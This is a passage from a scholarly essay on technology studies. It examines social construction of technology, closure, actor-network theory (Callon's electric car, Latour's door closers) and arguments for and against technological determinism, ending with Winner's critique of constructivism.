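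Rosen follows one dispute in detail, about the angles of the frame. The first custom builders copied the Schwinn frame, which had a head tube (the tube that holds the front fork) at 68 degrees and a seat tube at 70. These shallow angles placed the rider well back and the front wheel out ahead, which was safe on a fast descent, but the front wheel tended to lift on a climb. Riders in the logging country of the American Northwest had to steer over small logs, and builders there made the frame steeper. By about 1989 most manufacturers had settled on about 71 degrees for the head tube and 73 or 74 for the seat tube, which allowed a rider to both climb and descend.

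The frame angles seemed to have reached closure, but by 1992 several manufacturers were varying them with the size of the frame and advertising the result as "proportional geometry". They had redefined a problem about terrain as one about riders' bodies. One designer told Rosen that the angles had nothing to do with the bike's performance. Pinch and Bijker had described redefinition as a way to end disputes, but here it opened up the design and increased the number of models.

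Rosen attributes the constant change to the economic system. Firms in the late twentieth century competed by supplying small, specialised markets, and a finished design would have left them with nothing new to sell. His evidence also points to a technical cause. Traditional British frame builders joined the tubes inside cast sockets called lugs, which came at fixed angles, and only a large order justified the cost of altering the castings. Taiwanese factories welded the tubes together and designed the frames on computers, which cut design time from days to minutes. This made variety cheap, and it is hard to believe that manufacturers would otherwise have offered so much of it.

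He concedes that mountain bikes had become stable "at a certain level", since they all had fat tyres, flat handlebars and many gears, and most kept the diamond frame of the 1890s. Whether the design has closed therefore depends on the level of detail considered. The diamond frame was settled a century ago, but tube angles were still open in 1992. Pinch and Bijker gave no rule for choosing the level, so two historians could agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether its design had closed. The problem has had practical consequences. Cox (2018), in *Rethinking bicycle histories*, finds that popular writers have taken the "stabilisation" of the safety bicycle to mean that the machine had no significant history afterwards.

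### Clayton's attack on the bicycle history

In 2002 the cycling historian Nick Clayton attacked Pinch and Bijker's original case study of the bicycle in *SCOT: Does It Answer?*, published in the journal *Technology and Culture*. He accused them of using unreliable second-hand histories and getting important facts wrong, and argued that a theory built on bad history deserved little confidence. Bijker and Pinch replied in the same issue that corrections to the bicycle story did not overturn the programme.

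How much factual errors would weaken the theory depends on which facts are wrong. Errors about the date or mechanism of a particular model would matter little. The redefinition of the air tyre is fairly secure, since the columnist of 1901 described it long before anyone had a theory of closure to defend.

The claim about the role of women and elderly men is much easier to challenge. Pinch and Bijker's argument requires that these groups influenced what manufacturers built, not just that they disliked the Ordinary. Rosen, who was sympathetic to the programme, had already complained that Pinch and Bijker say nothing about how many of these people cycled or which classes they came from. Suppose that manufacturers lowered the wheel mainly because young men were also tired of falling off, and did so when they could obtain a reliable chain. Interpretive flexibility would still describe the groups'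 different opinions of the Ordinary, but those differences would not explain the design, so the bicycle would no longer be evidence that interpretive flexibility matters.

Bijker and Pinch were right that one faulty case does not refute a method, and the fluorescent lamp study draws on letters written at the time. But for two decades the bicycle had been the standard demonstration that the method works. If they can give up the facts of that case and keep all of their conclusions, the case was only ever an illustration, and support for the theory has to come from other evidence.

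### Whether closure explains anything

Closure explains an outcome if a historian can say what ended the dispute and why it ended in favour of one party. Without that, writing that a design won because the controversy closed only repeats that it won.

Thomas Misa (1992), in *Controversy and Closure in Technological Change*, defines closure as the process that turns controversy into consensus, insists that nothing guarantees it, and looks for its particular causes. One of his cases is the nineteenth-century American argument over what to call "steel". Professional metallurgists wanted to define it by its carbon content, which would have made their measurements necessary. Steelmakers used the word for any metal that had melted completely in production. While steel fetched a higher price than iron, a good deal of money depended on the definition. The steelmakers' usage prevailed once that premium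 had disappeared, largely because thousands of them carried on as before. Prices and working habits explain this result, for which "closure" is a convenient name.

A dispute can also end because one party changes the conditions under which others judge it. Geof Bowker, in *What's in a Patent?*, studied Schlumberger, a French company that lowered electrical instruments into oil wells to identify the rock. Its patents were weak, and it lost a legal battle over them. But while the lawyers argued, its engineers gained so much experience in the oil fields that drillers came to depend on their readings, and the legal question hardly mattered by the time it was settled. Bowker found a purely constructivist reading of these events inadequate because, in his view, "both physical and social reality exerted a definite influence".

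Rhetorical closure, one of Pinch and Bijker's two mechanisms, meets the test poorly. Saying that people stopped worrying because an advertisement persuaded them leaves unexplained why that advertisement succeeded when others failed. Redefinition, the other mechanism, does better because it identifies a new problem and a group that cares about it, and a researcher can check whether that group changed its mind at the right time. Bijker's account of the lamp does best because it identifies what each side stood to gain or lose, which explains both why the utilities resisted and why they accepted a brighter lamp.

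These explanations concern how a dispute ended, but the idea of closure does little to explain why the result then lasts. Cyclists of the 1890s may have agreed on the diamond frame, but their agreement does not explain why British firms were still brazing tubes into lugs a century later. The cost of new castings explains part of it, and economists who study lock-in start from costs of that kind.

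## Actor-network theory and the agency of things

Michel Callon and Bruno Latour in Paris and John Law in Britain thought that social arrangements last because people build them into things such as walls, machines, documents and money. Their approach, actor-network theory (ANT), took shape during the 1980s. *What has become of critique* lists "enrolment theory" and "the sociology of translation" among ANT's other names, and notes that Latour rejected the label in 1999 and accepted it again six years later.

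### Society as a result

Pinch and Bijker began with social groups and asked what each group wanted from a machine. Callon, in *Some elements of a sociology of translation* (1986), objected that sociologists of science let the people they studied argue about nature, but not about what society consists of. He and Latour treated both nature and society as unsettled. This extended Bloor's symmetry from true and false beliefs to people and things. *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* calls their rule "generalized symmetry".

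A historian who follows this rule cannot use society to explain technology, because the same ties between people and things produce both. The epigraph that the French translators chose for Murdoch's *Vers une géographie des associations hétérogènes* is a line Latour wrote in 1986: "Society is not what holds us together, it is what is held together."

Latour illustrates the point with the Kodak camera, in a chapter of Law's collection *A Sociology of Monsters* (1991). He divides George Eastman's work into numbered versions and finds that versions 8 to 29 were neither profitable nor efficient. The camera became both only around version 36. Until then amateurs did not know that they needed photography, and stockholders waited twenty years to decide whether plates, film or Kodak cameras served their interests best. Because only the late versions created the demand, a historian cannot use it to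 explain the early ones.

Pinch and Bijker had already argued that a machine's success is a result of its development and so cannot explain it. Latour extends this argument to the interests of social groups. It fits amateur photographers better than the American electricity utilities, which had an interest in selling electricity long before anyone offered them a fluorescent lamp.

Callon and Latour call the process that creates such interests "translation." One party tells another what the other wants, and offers its own project as the way to get it. Latour's example is a letter that Louis Pasteur sent to the French education minister in August 1864, asking for 2,500 francs. Pasteur gave a minister who cared about exports a reason to pay for microscopy by reminding him that wine exports to England were valuable, pointing out how little chemists knew about wine, and offering to study the microscopic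 organism that ferments grape juice.

"Enrolment" means getting others to accept the roles that a plan gives them, and it can fail at any point. Latour suggests that the minister might have worried more about silk, or the ferments might have died in Pasteur's cultures. He calls anything that acts in this sense an "actant", whether it is a minister or a ferment. The word comes from semiotics, the study of signs, and does not imply intention.

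### The French electric car

In *Society in the Making* (1987), Callon applied these ideas to the VEL, an electric car that engineers at Electricité de France (EDF), the state electricity monopoly, proposed in the early 1970s. The engineers planned a society to go with the car. They expected the French to tire of noise, fumes and cars as status symbols. The Compagnie Générale d'Electricité (CGE) would develop the motor and batteries, Renault would assemble the chassis and make the bodies, and ministries would subsidise interested towns. Improved lead batteries would serve public transport first. Fuel cells could later open up the private market, with speeds of up to 90 kilometres an hour, if chemists found a safe catalyst cheaper than platinum.

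For three years nobody contradicted EDF. Renault's engineers knew little electrochemistry, so they worked hard on the VEL and hired specialist laboratories, which at first confirmed EDF's forecasts. A sudden rise in oil prices then made petrol cars more expensive to run. But the cheap catalysts soon became contaminated, which made the fuel cells useless.

Renault, which EDF had reduced to a maker of car bodies, attacked the rest of the plan. Its engineers argued that the zinc-air battery, another of EDF's hopes, was a gamble by a handful of CGE researchers and would require service stations across the country to replace the used electrolyte. They added that the protest movements had gone quiet and that manufacturers could easily make petrol cars cleaner. Within a few months, nobody believed in the VEL.

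Callon describes the catalysts and Renault in the same terms, as entities that refused the roles EDF had assigned them. He traces the collapse to EDF's simplifications. Its engineers treated a town as a council that wanted clean transport, and a fuel cell as a device with a few known properties. This made the fuel cell a "black box", something people rely on without looking inside. Once the catalyst failed, the engineers had to deal with everything in the box, including electrolytes, hydrogen atoms and the price of precious metals.

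Unlike a strict constructivist, Callon can say that drivers kept their petrol cars partly because a catalyst did not work. He declines to rank the causes by importance. He thinks a cheap catalyst might have saved the plan, but several of Renault's objections would still have stood.

Callon also proposes that sociologists test their theories by following the commercial fate of projects like the VEL. EDF's engineers had reasoned much like Alain Touraine, who expected protest movements to carry France into a post-industrial age. Renault's engineers had reasoned like Pierre Bourdieu, who held that consumers use goods to mark their status. But Callon's own account is an argument against this kind of test, because if the outcome depended on a catalyst, the VEL's failure reveals little about whether Touraine or Bourdieu understood French drivers better.

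### Door closers and hotel keys

Latour (1992), in *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, examines objects that mostly do work, such as the door of La Halle aux Cuirs, a building in Paris that housed a centre for the history of science. He identifies what an object does by listing what people would have to do without it. A hinged door lets each visitor enter with a push, when they would otherwise have to break through the wall and then rebuild it.

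Visitors forget to shut the door, however, and the cold comes in. The occupants can hire a porter, or they can fit a spring or a hydraulic closer. Latour calls handing over a task in this way "delegation". A porter needs daily supervision and may still fall asleep on the job, whereas hinges need only occasional oil once a carpenter has fitted them. Delegating a task to a thing puts most of the effort at the start, which helps explain why some arrangements last after the people who made them stop paying attention to them.

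The device in turn requires certain behaviour from its users, which Latour, following his colleague Madeleine Akrich, calls "prescription". A door with a strong spring slams, so people have to pass through quickly. A hydraulic closer shuts the door gently, but it is powered by the push of whoever opens the door, and Latour's young nephews and his grandmother could not push hard enough. It also hinders anyone carrying packages. A designer can exclude all these people without meaning to.

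Latour's hotel key example comes from the same 1991 chapter as the Kodak camera. A manager wants guests to leave their keys at the front desk. He asks them to and puts up a notice, but many still walk off with their keys. He then attaches a heavy metal weight to each key, and most guests are glad to hand it in, whether or not they care about the rule.

*Artifacts as Social Agents* (Brey 2005) gives an example that contrasts with the key. Pink baby clothes encourage adults to treat a girl as sweet and passive, but only in societies where people read pink as feminine. The key's metal weight is a nuisance even to a guest who cannot read the notice. An account based on shared meanings, such as SCOT, can explain the effect of the clothes but has much more trouble explaining the effect of the weight.

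Latour goes further and claims that people delegate "values, duties, and ethics" to objects. He thinks sociologists who find human morality too weak to hold society together have overlooked the objects that help to do so, the "missing masses" of his title. His examples show that good conduct depends less on conscience than moralists tend to assume, but not that a key has duties. The manager decided what guests ought to do and made it the easier course, and people who dislike such a rule can often get round it. Latour describes telling his mechanics to disconnect the sensor that forced him to wear his seat belt.

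### The dispute with Collins and Yearley

The sociologists Harry Collins and Steven Yearley attacked ANT in a 1992 essay, "Epistemological Chicken". The title compares sociologists who adopt ever more radical positions to children who dare one another to run across a busy road. One of their main targets was Callon's 1986 study of Saint-Brieuc Bay in Brittany, where three researchers tried to get scallop larvae to attach to collectors. Callon had described both the larvae that failed to attach and the fishermen who raided the protected stock as parties that had abandoned the researchers' project.

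Collins and Yearley asked how Callon knew what the larvae did. If he relied on marine biologists, he had accepted the experts' account of nature, which sociologists of science had spent years learning to question. If he meant only that biologists believed the larvae had failed to attach, he had written an ordinary study of human beliefs. They made a similar complaint about Latour's door closer, because his list of what people would do without it depends on conventional technical knowledge. They concluded that ANT sounded radical but left scientists and engineers, once again, as the authorities on what things do.

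Callon and Latour replied in the same volume that their critics imagined a single scale running from nature to society, so that any power a sociologist denied to society had to go back to nature and its experts. They said ANT treats nature and society as results of the same work. While a controversy lasts, the experts themselves disagree about what a thing can do, so the sociologist has no settled authority to defer to. Callon and Latour also accused Collins and Yearley of taking society for granted, much as scientists take nature for granted.

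The electric car case supports part of each argument. EDF's and Renault's engineers disagreed about the zinc-air battery, so Callon could not have just deferred to "the engineers". But he states as fact that the catalysts became contaminated, which he learned from ministry archives and interviews with the people involved. Collins and Yearley were right that a sociologist in his position depends on experts. That dependence is a poor reason to leave the catalyst out, because the explanation would then be wrong. Believing an electrochemist about a catalyst also does not give her any special say over whether France should have electric cars.

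### How a small actor becomes a large one

Callon and Latour (1981), in *Unscrewing the Big Leviathan*, had earlier asked how some actors, such as states and large firms, become so much bigger than others. The title refers to Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people create a sovereign by authorising one person to act for them all. Callon and Latour held that a large actor, or "macro-actor", is the same kind of thing as a small one but sits on top of more black boxes. They compared people with baboons, which must constantly renew their ties through direct contact. People can settle a relationship with a contract, a uniform or a wall and move on to the next. Latour (1999) repeated this point when he denied that "network" meant a Society standing behind local interactions.

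Callon's account of the VEL shows that an actor's size depends on chains of ties that can break. EDF relied on fuel cells, which relied on catalysts, and on town councils, which relied on middle-class voters. While these ties seemed secure, EDF could treat Renault, a major car manufacturer, as a subcontractor. When the catalysts failed, Renault regained its position within months.

This kind of growth can also reinforce itself. An actor that no longer has to negotiate its old ties can put its effort into new ones, and each new tie makes others more dependent on the actor.

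### Irreversibility and the autonomy thesis

In his chapter of Law's collection, Callon asked when such growth becomes hard to undo. He studied "techno-economic networks", in which researchers, firms and users develop and distribute a product by exchanging texts, machines, skills and money. A network converges as its members accept one another's definitions and work under common rules. In a highly convergent network, a salesperson with an angry customer knows at once which engineer to call and how to describe the problem.

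Callon calls a translation irreversible to the extent that it shapes what people do next and they cannot return to the time when it was one option among several. Mutual dependence is one cause, because changing one element means changing many others. Training is another, because a skilled machinist cannot work without his machine, and the machine's further development depends on engineers with the right specialism. Standards have a similar effect, since a new device that does not fit the existing plugs is at a disadvantage however good it is.

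He also describes the limiting case, a network so convergent and standardised that "the actors have no choice". They can calculate costs and returns, but the network determines what they do. Ellul could have accepted much of this description, since his idea of self-augmentation also made individual intentions nearly irrelevant.

Latour nevertheless dismissed the autonomous machine as "a worn-out commonplace" of moralists who had never noticed how many people it takes to keep a machine going. This objection does not apply to Ellul, whose argument depended on people being willing to adopt innovations.

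Callon rejects the strict version of the autonomy thesis, since contracts, laws and training help hold his networks together. But while one of these networks is fully convergent, it fits the popular version of the thesis, which is about loss of control.

Callon sets limits that Ellul, who wrote about technique as a whole, did not. He maintains that every translation is reversible in principle, that markets and industries sometimes collapse, and that networks stabilise only in certain places and at certain times. Their remaining disagreement is about how far such networks extend and how long they last, which is an empirical question.

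Callon also treats talk of autonomous technology as something to explain. Normally, people see a nuclear power station as a link in a chain between the generating company and its customers. When fallout from Chernobyl contaminated reindeer in Lapland and sheep in Wales, people began to see the station as a source of events in its own right, and talk of runaway technology became more common. This explains well when people come to believe that technology is autonomous, but it leaves open whether they are right.

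### Predicting which networks will hold

Latour admits in his 1991 chapter that he can predict the fate of an innovation only in the cases "that interest us the least", where it is already a black box. Callon similarly thinks that a few variables are enough to describe a convergent network, but that with an unsettled one "it is better just to tell a story". In *Reassembling the Social*, Latour (2005) compares ANT to a pencil or a brush rather than to a shape drawn with it, and on that view ANT should not be faulted for failing to make predictions.

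Callon does, however, offer one testable proposition, that a network with more numerous and varied ties is more likely to resist its rivals. He also suggests measuring convergence by counting how often a particular translation appears in the relevant texts.

The VEL is a hard case for this measure. Around 1973, EDF's publications, its applications for government funds and the electrochemists' advice all supported the same plan, and Renault had not voiced its doubts. A count of texts would probably have shown strong convergence shortly before the collapse. The proposition gives the right answer only if the researcher ignores ties that exist on paper and counts only those already in use, such as the petrol car's filling stations and factories. But every new technology has few ties of that kind, so the amended rule would always favour the established one, and would have predicted that the car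 could not replace the horse.

Latour's test is to compare what a promoter says others want with what those others say themselves. In the case of the VEL, this might have exposed Renault's reluctance, if anyone had asked its engineers in confidence. It could not have exposed the problem with the catalysts, because catalysts cannot answer questions. A sociologist would have had to ask the electrochemists, whose first answer was wrong.

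Callon wrote in 1987 that EDF's failure might prove short-lived. Electric cars did eventually reach a mass market, and Renault became one of their manufacturers. These cars ran on lithium-ion batteries, which were not part of EDF's plan.

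## The case against determinism, premise by premise

Pinch, Bijker, Callon and Latour disagreed about why machines succeed, but they all rejected technological determinism. The economist Clive Lawson calls this rejection one of the few points of agreement in the recent literature on technology, and suspects that the agreement hides a problem.

### A term of abuse

The media scholar Daniel Chandler (1995) warned students that modern sociologists often used "deterministic" as a term of abuse. The historian Ronald Kline and the sociologist Michael Lynch made similar remarks about technology studies, where determinism had become an insult or a straw position.

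For *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe searched Google Scholar for "technological determinism" in three leading journals, *Science, Technology & Human Values*, *Social Studies of Science* and *Technology and Culture*, and took the 20 highest-ranked results from each. He writes that mainly critics use the term, to dismiss certain kinds of claim. The sample of 60 is small, and the search probably favours critics, because people who think technology has a logic of its own seldom call themselves determinists. The sample is better evidence of how scholars use the term than of how many accept some version of the idea.

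Later work has been no less critical of determinism. In *Acting Upon Us*, Tudge and Schmitt (2026) state that STS and the disciplines around it "have conclusively rejected" it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), published a few months later, criticizes AI risk scenarios as "technologically deterministic".

### The argument

Constructivists seldom set out their case as a single argument, but it can be put together from their work as follows:

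1. Close histories show that the designs of machines could have turned out differently.
2. If designs could have turned out differently, technology has no inner logic.
3. Artefacts affect people only through the ways people interpret them and choose to use them.
4. Technology therefore neither develops by its own logic nor shapes society.

The first two premises are directed at the autonomy of technical change, and the third at the claim that machines make history.

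### How constructivists chose their cases

Good evidence supports the first premise in particular cases. In the letters about the fluorescent lamp, for example, managers negotiate how brightly Americans would light their offices. It is much less clear that such cases are typical. Pinch and Bijker adapted their method from Collins, who began with scientific controversies, where a researcher should expect to find people who wanted different things. Pinch and Bijker had complained that earlier historians wrote almost entirely about successes. Choosing disputed machines corrects that bias but overrepresents disagreement.

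Much technical change involves no recorded dispute. MacKenzie and Wajcman's *Introductory essay* (1999) quotes S. C. Gilfillan's description of technical change as "a perpetual accretion of little details", a process he traced in the gradual evolution of the ship. The people who made these improvements were usually anonymous, and many were craft workers with no scientific training. Such improvements leave few angry letters or court records, so researchers who study controversies will rarely come across them. They may also have had social causes, but studies of controversies cannot show this.

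The media researchers Schroeder and Ling, whom Paragas and Lin quote, object that constructivist case studies are so tied to their contexts that they are hard to compare or generalize from. *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* recommends that philosophers use empirical studies to test general claims about technical change. For that purpose, researchers would do better to start from a list compiled for another reason, such as a class of patents or a manufacturer's catalogue, and record how often a rival design was a real possibility.

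Disagreement over a technology does not prove that the outcome was open. Electricité de France had ministries and large firms behind its electric car, but the cheap catalysts in the fuel cell failed. To show that a losing design could have won, a historian has to show that it could have worked. The first premise is therefore easier for a mild constructivist to defend than for a strong one, because only the mild one can say that the Facile bicycle was rideable and that the fuel cell was useless.

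### Form and function

The second premise rests on a confusion between a device's form and its function. The bicycle could have had different wheels, a different frame and a different drive, but this does not show that the industrial countries could have gone without any cheap means of personal transport. Showing that would require evidence that every workable version might have failed, and the history of the bicycle only provides comparisons between versions.

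However, a determinist who makes claims only about function can make them so vague that no evidence would count against them, such as "People will find faster ways to travel." A useful claim names the function in advance, lists the materials and skills that make it possible, and sets a time limit. For instance, a determinist might claim that within a few decades of cheap steel tubing and reliable chains becoming available, some firm will sell a pedal-driven vehicle that an ordinary worker can afford. This claim could turn out to be false, and the quarrels among cyclists in the 1880s have almost no bearing on it.

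Form still matters a lot to the people who use a machine. The Ordinary already let its rider travel quickly under his own power, but it suited few people besides athletic young men. A historian could be right that something like the bicycle was bound to arrive and still not know whether women would be able to ride it.

MacKenzie and Wajcman offer a better argument for the second premise than the fact that designs vary. They accept that new technology mostly comes from existing technology, as the turbojet came from a long tradition of work on water and gas turbines. But they think that engineers use an earlier achievement as a resource, and that there is always more than one way to use a resource. Their example is the German V-2 missile. After the war, the Americans had actual V-2s and most of the design team, while the Soviets painstakingly built replicas with help from some of the designers.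 Both countries developed later ballistic missiles by modifying the V-2.

The V-2 case can also be read as evidence for determinism. The United States and the Soviet Union had opposed economic systems, yet engineers in both started from the same rocket and developed it for much the same purpose. Military rivalry explains why both governments wanted missiles, but not why the V-2 was the sensible place for both to start. That had more to do with what the rocket could already do.

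The "inner logic" of technology needs a definition before anyone can reject it. Variation in design is good evidence against an inner logic that puts every society on the same track, but not against one in which existing techniques make some next steps easy and others impossible, since an engineer may have several easy steps to choose from.

In *A Note on Technological Determinism*, taken from a 1989 conference paper, Miles (2003) worries that critics have lost sight of this weaker sense. He denies that technology has a momentum of its own but compares innovators to sculptors, whose work depends on the stone as well as on their taste. He considers the complaint that firms sold entertainment gadgets but no machine for making beds or ironing because most innovators were men. Miles accepts that gender matters, but he points out that innovators often start with a technical principle that is already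 understood and then look for uses. The microchip had many possible uses, and a machine that makes beds was not an obvious one. Both explanations can be true, but a critic who cites only the innovators' attitudes has not shown that the missing machine was feasible.

### Effects that nobody chose

According to Times Higher Education's *Ghouls in the machine* (1997), the book *The Machine at Work* argues strongly against the third premise, that technology has a given essence or capacity that acts independently on how people work.

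A bullet is the obvious counterexample because, as Miles observes, it can leave "a very nasty hole in you" whatever you believe about bullets. He treats drugs as a less clear case, since at doses too low to cause narcosis, a user's reaction depends heavily on what she expects and how she understands the experience. Constructivists may answer that wounds are physical effects and that their premise concerns social ones.

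The historian Lynn White famously argued that the stirrup produced feudalism. A rider without stirrups could easily fall off if he swung a sword too hard, whereas stirrups joined man and horse into one fighting unit. This way of fighting needed armour, warhorses and long training, so society had to be reorganised to support an elite of mounted warriors. MacKenzie and Wajcman regard the story as more parable than history. The stirrup may have had this effect among the Franks, but it did not in Anglo-Saxon England before the Norman Conquest. The difference was due to wider conditions, such as the decline of European trade, which had made land the only reliable source of wealth.

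This is a strong objection to White, but it gives little support to the third premise. It shows that the stirrup's effect depended on circumstances, as a match's effect depends on oxygen, but not that it depended on how people interpreted the stirrup. A fall in trade constrained the Franks whatever they thought about stirrups.

Miles has evidence that fits the premise better. Firms in France, Germany and Britain used numerically controlled machine tools in different ways, so the tool did not determine how managers organised the work. Some determinists reply that competition will eventually eliminate the less efficient arrangements. Miles doubts this, because real markets do not select so reliably and because makers produce many variants of any one tool. Dafoe's theory relies on competition between groups. A comparison of three countries cannot show whether such pressure is strong enough to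 eliminate less efficient arrangements over long periods.

The hardest cases for the premise are effects that result from people's choices but that nobody chose. Every Skolt herder who bought a snowmobile interpreted the machine in some way, but none of them saw it as a cause of the inequality that followed. Many families then had to give up herding, regardless of what they thought of snowmobiles.

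The conclusion also does not follow from the third premise, because machines could affect society only through people's decisions and still be a cause of social change. A rise in the price of bread affects shoppers only through their decisions, and economists still call it a cause of lower sales. A technology can shape a society in the same way by changing what is cheap, safe or possible.

MacKenzie and Wajcman draw a more modest conclusion than the one in step 4. They say that determinism as a theory of society contains "a partial truth" and addresses a good question, though hard versions oversimplify the answer. They firmly reject it only as a theory of technology, where it assumes that technical change comes from outside society. The evidence supports them on both points.

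### Whether anyone held the view

Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, doubts that any scholars think technology changes society in a predictable, lawlike way. He says critics have often mislabelled Ellul and Winner as such determinists, when both argued that technology seems autonomous because societies have stopped subjecting it to political scrutiny. If so, he concludes, constructivists spent years attacking the wrong target, at least politically.

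Some scholars did hold the determinist views that constructivists attacked. Feenberg, in *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, recalls a "wave of technological determinism" in the humanities and social sciences after the Second World War. Some writers praised technology for modernising society and others blamed it for a crisis of culture, but both groups treated it as the key to modern life. Hess (2015), in *Power, Ideology, and Technological Determinism*, faults some of the scholarly work for explaining historical change by a single cause and for treating technology as something that arrives from outside society. He also repeats Winner's warning not to throw out the baby with "the methodological bath water".

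Few people defended determinism as a doctrine, but many assumed something close to it. Detailed histories of particular technologies were a good way to correct that careless assumption. They are a much weaker argument against writers such as Heilbroner, who had already said that society also shapes technology.

### The charge of fatalism

Critics also object to determinism on political grounds. MacKenzie and Wajcman say the belief that technology "just changes" encourages passivity, because people then ask how to adapt to technical change instead of how to shape it. Winston (2007) calls the doctrine's disempowering effect its "gravest problem". He adds that it excuses sellers as well as buyers, since global media companies can claim to have no more influence over their industry than their customers do. *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026) urges computing researchers to reject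 determinism and "reclaim our agency".

These are reasons to dislike what people do with determinism, but they have no bearing on whether it is true. Rejecting determinism because it is disempowering confuses the two questions. A flood forecast may discourage a town from building a wall, but the town's discouragement is not evidence about whether the river will flood.

Critics also tend to equate determinism with fatalism, the belief that an outcome will come about whatever anyone does. But a determinist can hold that people's actions help cause what happens, and that those actions have causes too. Ellul rejected the charge of fatalism. In a passage that Garlock quotes in *Contemporary Approaches for the Study of Technology and Society*, he granted that necessity governs human beings but insisted that they can still "overcome necessity", and he called that act freedom.

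Whether determinist beliefs make people passive is a separate empirical question, and the history is mixed. *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2026), by the historian G. Pascal Zachary, discusses the letter about uranium that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in August 1939. Leo Szilard, who wrote most of it, thought a nuclear chain reaction would almost certainly be possible in the immediate future and warned that it could lead to a new type of bomb. The letter helped start the Manhattan Project, which aimed to build the bomb before Germany, whose own effort never became a sustained one. The belief that a weapon was coming made these people extremely active, but it did so by persuading them to build the weapon first, so critics could fairly say that it narrowed their idea of what action was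 possible.

### Studying determinism as a belief

Sally Wyatt, a Dutch-based scholar of technology, argued in *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism* (2008) that her colleagues could not simply dismiss a belief so many people held. She distinguished four kinds of determinism:

- Justificatory determinism is what people use to defend a decision, as when an employer presents job losses as the unavoidable result of new machinery.
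- Descriptive determinism is the account of technology and society that scholars identify in other people's work and reject.
- Methodological determinism is a way of doing research, in which the historian begins with the technologies available to a society. Wyatt associated it with Heilbroner.
- Normative determinism concerns technology that has become detached from political accountability, and is close to Winner's idea of autonomous technology.

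The constructivist argument is against descriptive determinism. A historian who accepts it can still start with the available technologies, provided she goes on to look at other causes. The argument also cannot show that a particular power grid or weapons programme is under political control, because that depends on the institutions in charge of it.

Dotson studied the justificatory and normative kinds together. He calls determinism a "governing mentality", a set of tacit assumptions that shapes political life, and thinks it leads people from "we can build this" to "we ought to". His main example comes from the historian Shane Hamilton's work on the word "agribusiness", which powerful Americans used in the mid-twentieth century to make large-scale, centralised farming seem inevitable. Dotson believes this use of the word helped shift farm policy towards corporate subsidies, and that advocates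 of local, less chemical-intensive farming are still struggling against the result.

Dotson describes a vicious circle in which people who think technology cannot be governed leave it to innovators and officials, and it then does escape democratic control. This is awkward for critics of determinism, because if he is right, the looser claim that technology escapes control is true of the societies that believe it, even though the cause is political.

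Dotson's second case suggests the belief may not be necessary. "Permissionless innovation", a phrase he traces to Vinton Cerf of Google, is the principle that governments should allow new technologies by default and deal with any problems later. Its supporters partly accept that a technology's consequences are uncertain, so they are not strict determinists, but they reach the same policy of leaving innovators alone. Hess attributes the slogan's success to large corporations and conservative donors, who built up think tanks and media outlets to spread a wider free-market ideology. He thinks a study of mentalities alone will miss these interests, and the farming case has the same weakness, because companies that stood to gain from subsidies would have lobbied for them whatever they were called.

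Work of this kind explains why people believe in determinism but does not test whether they are right. Sociologists who follow the symmetry principle deliberately leave out that test, so they cannot count the study as evidence that the belief is false. Testing the claim about farming would mean checking whether farms also grew larger and more mechanised in countries where nobody spoke of agribusiness.

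## What constructivist studies left out

Langdon Winner had criticised naive determinism, but in 1993 he also criticised the constructivists who had rejected it. In *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*, he accepted that they had a clear method for studying how people settle on a design, but he objected to what the method leaves out.

### Winner's objections

Winner's most basic complaint was that constructivists showed "an almost total disregard for the social consequences of technical choice". They explained why one device beat its rivals but usually did not ask how that device changed people's work, communities or power over one another. Bijker's study of the fluorescent lamp, which ends by describing brighter offices, is a partial exception.

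This neglect also weakens constructivist explanations, because the effects of one machine help determine who takes part in the next dispute. Winner described an example in 1980, the mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed from the late 1940s. Each machine cost more than $50,000 and suited only very large farms. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Designers later added electronic sorters, which again shifted wealth and power within the industry. A historian who listed the groups interested in the sorters would find few small growers, and would have to study the effects of the earlier machine to explain why.

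Winner also distrusted the idea of relevant social groups. The snowball method of finding these groups favours people who already have a voice. He asked about people who have no say in a dispute but must live with the result, and about those deliberately shut out. Political scientists had long argued that powerful people can keep a question off the agenda, in which case there is no controversy to study.

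He also argued that disputes between groups may reflect deeper economic and cultural structures, which determine the choices people face. The harvester illustrates this too. William Friedland and Amy Barton studied the case and concluded that its developers had not wanted to concentrate the industry. But American agricultural colleges had for decades tended to favour large farming companies in their research, so nobody had to plot, or even argue, for a machine that suited those companies.

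Finally, Winner objected that constructivists refused to judge outcomes. A researcher who treats every group's view of a technology even-handedly has no basis for saying that one outcome was worse than another, and Winner feared this neutrality would turn into political indifference.

### Power, resources and rules of access

Stewart Russell had raised a related problem in 1986, in a response to Pinch and Bijker's founding paper. In a passage that Klein and Kleinman quote, he argued that an explanation must cover both what groups think about an artefact and "what they are able to do about it". For example, if two people dislike the same bicycle, a manufacturer has more reason to listen to the one who can afford to buy another.

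Klein and Kleinman use this point to repair SCOT. They define social structures as "rules of play", formal or informal, that give some people more resources and options than others. They apply this definition to each part of SCOT, starting with how groups form. When the United States set up the Tennessee Valley Authority, a regional power and development agency, local farm groups influenced its design. Earlier agricultural programmes had produced those groups, which did not arise from a shared view of the new agency. The same project in another region might have met different groups and taken a different form.

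Rules of access determine which groups enter the "design forum" and settle the design. Klein and Kleinman point out that consumers were not represented when lamp makers and utilities negotiated over the fluorescent lamp. Bijker mentions that nobody informed the public, but he does not ask why a few firms could organise when millions of scattered customers could not.

Groups inside the forum may still be unequal. Klein and Kleinman distinguish four resources: money, influence over policy, the ability to appeal to common sense, and a link to an earlier technology that people already like. One group may also depend on another. The lamp makers could not promote lighting without the utilities, which helps explain why they accepted a lamp that suited the utilities.

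This repair supplies causes for closure, but it becomes circular if a historian infers a group's power from its success. The historian has to measure power independently, for example by market share, patents or seats on a committee. Klein and Kleinman left the empirical work to others, but some of their suggestions could be tested this way. They expect employers to dictate the design of factory machinery where workers are poorly organised, and to negotiate it where labour, business and the state are all highly organised.

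### What constructivists replied

Pinch, Steve Woolgar and Mark Elam argued with Winner in the same journal over the following months. In 1996 Pinch granted that critics who complained about the neglect of power and social structure had a point. He blamed this neglect on the early choice of cases, which concentrated on design, rather than on the approach itself.

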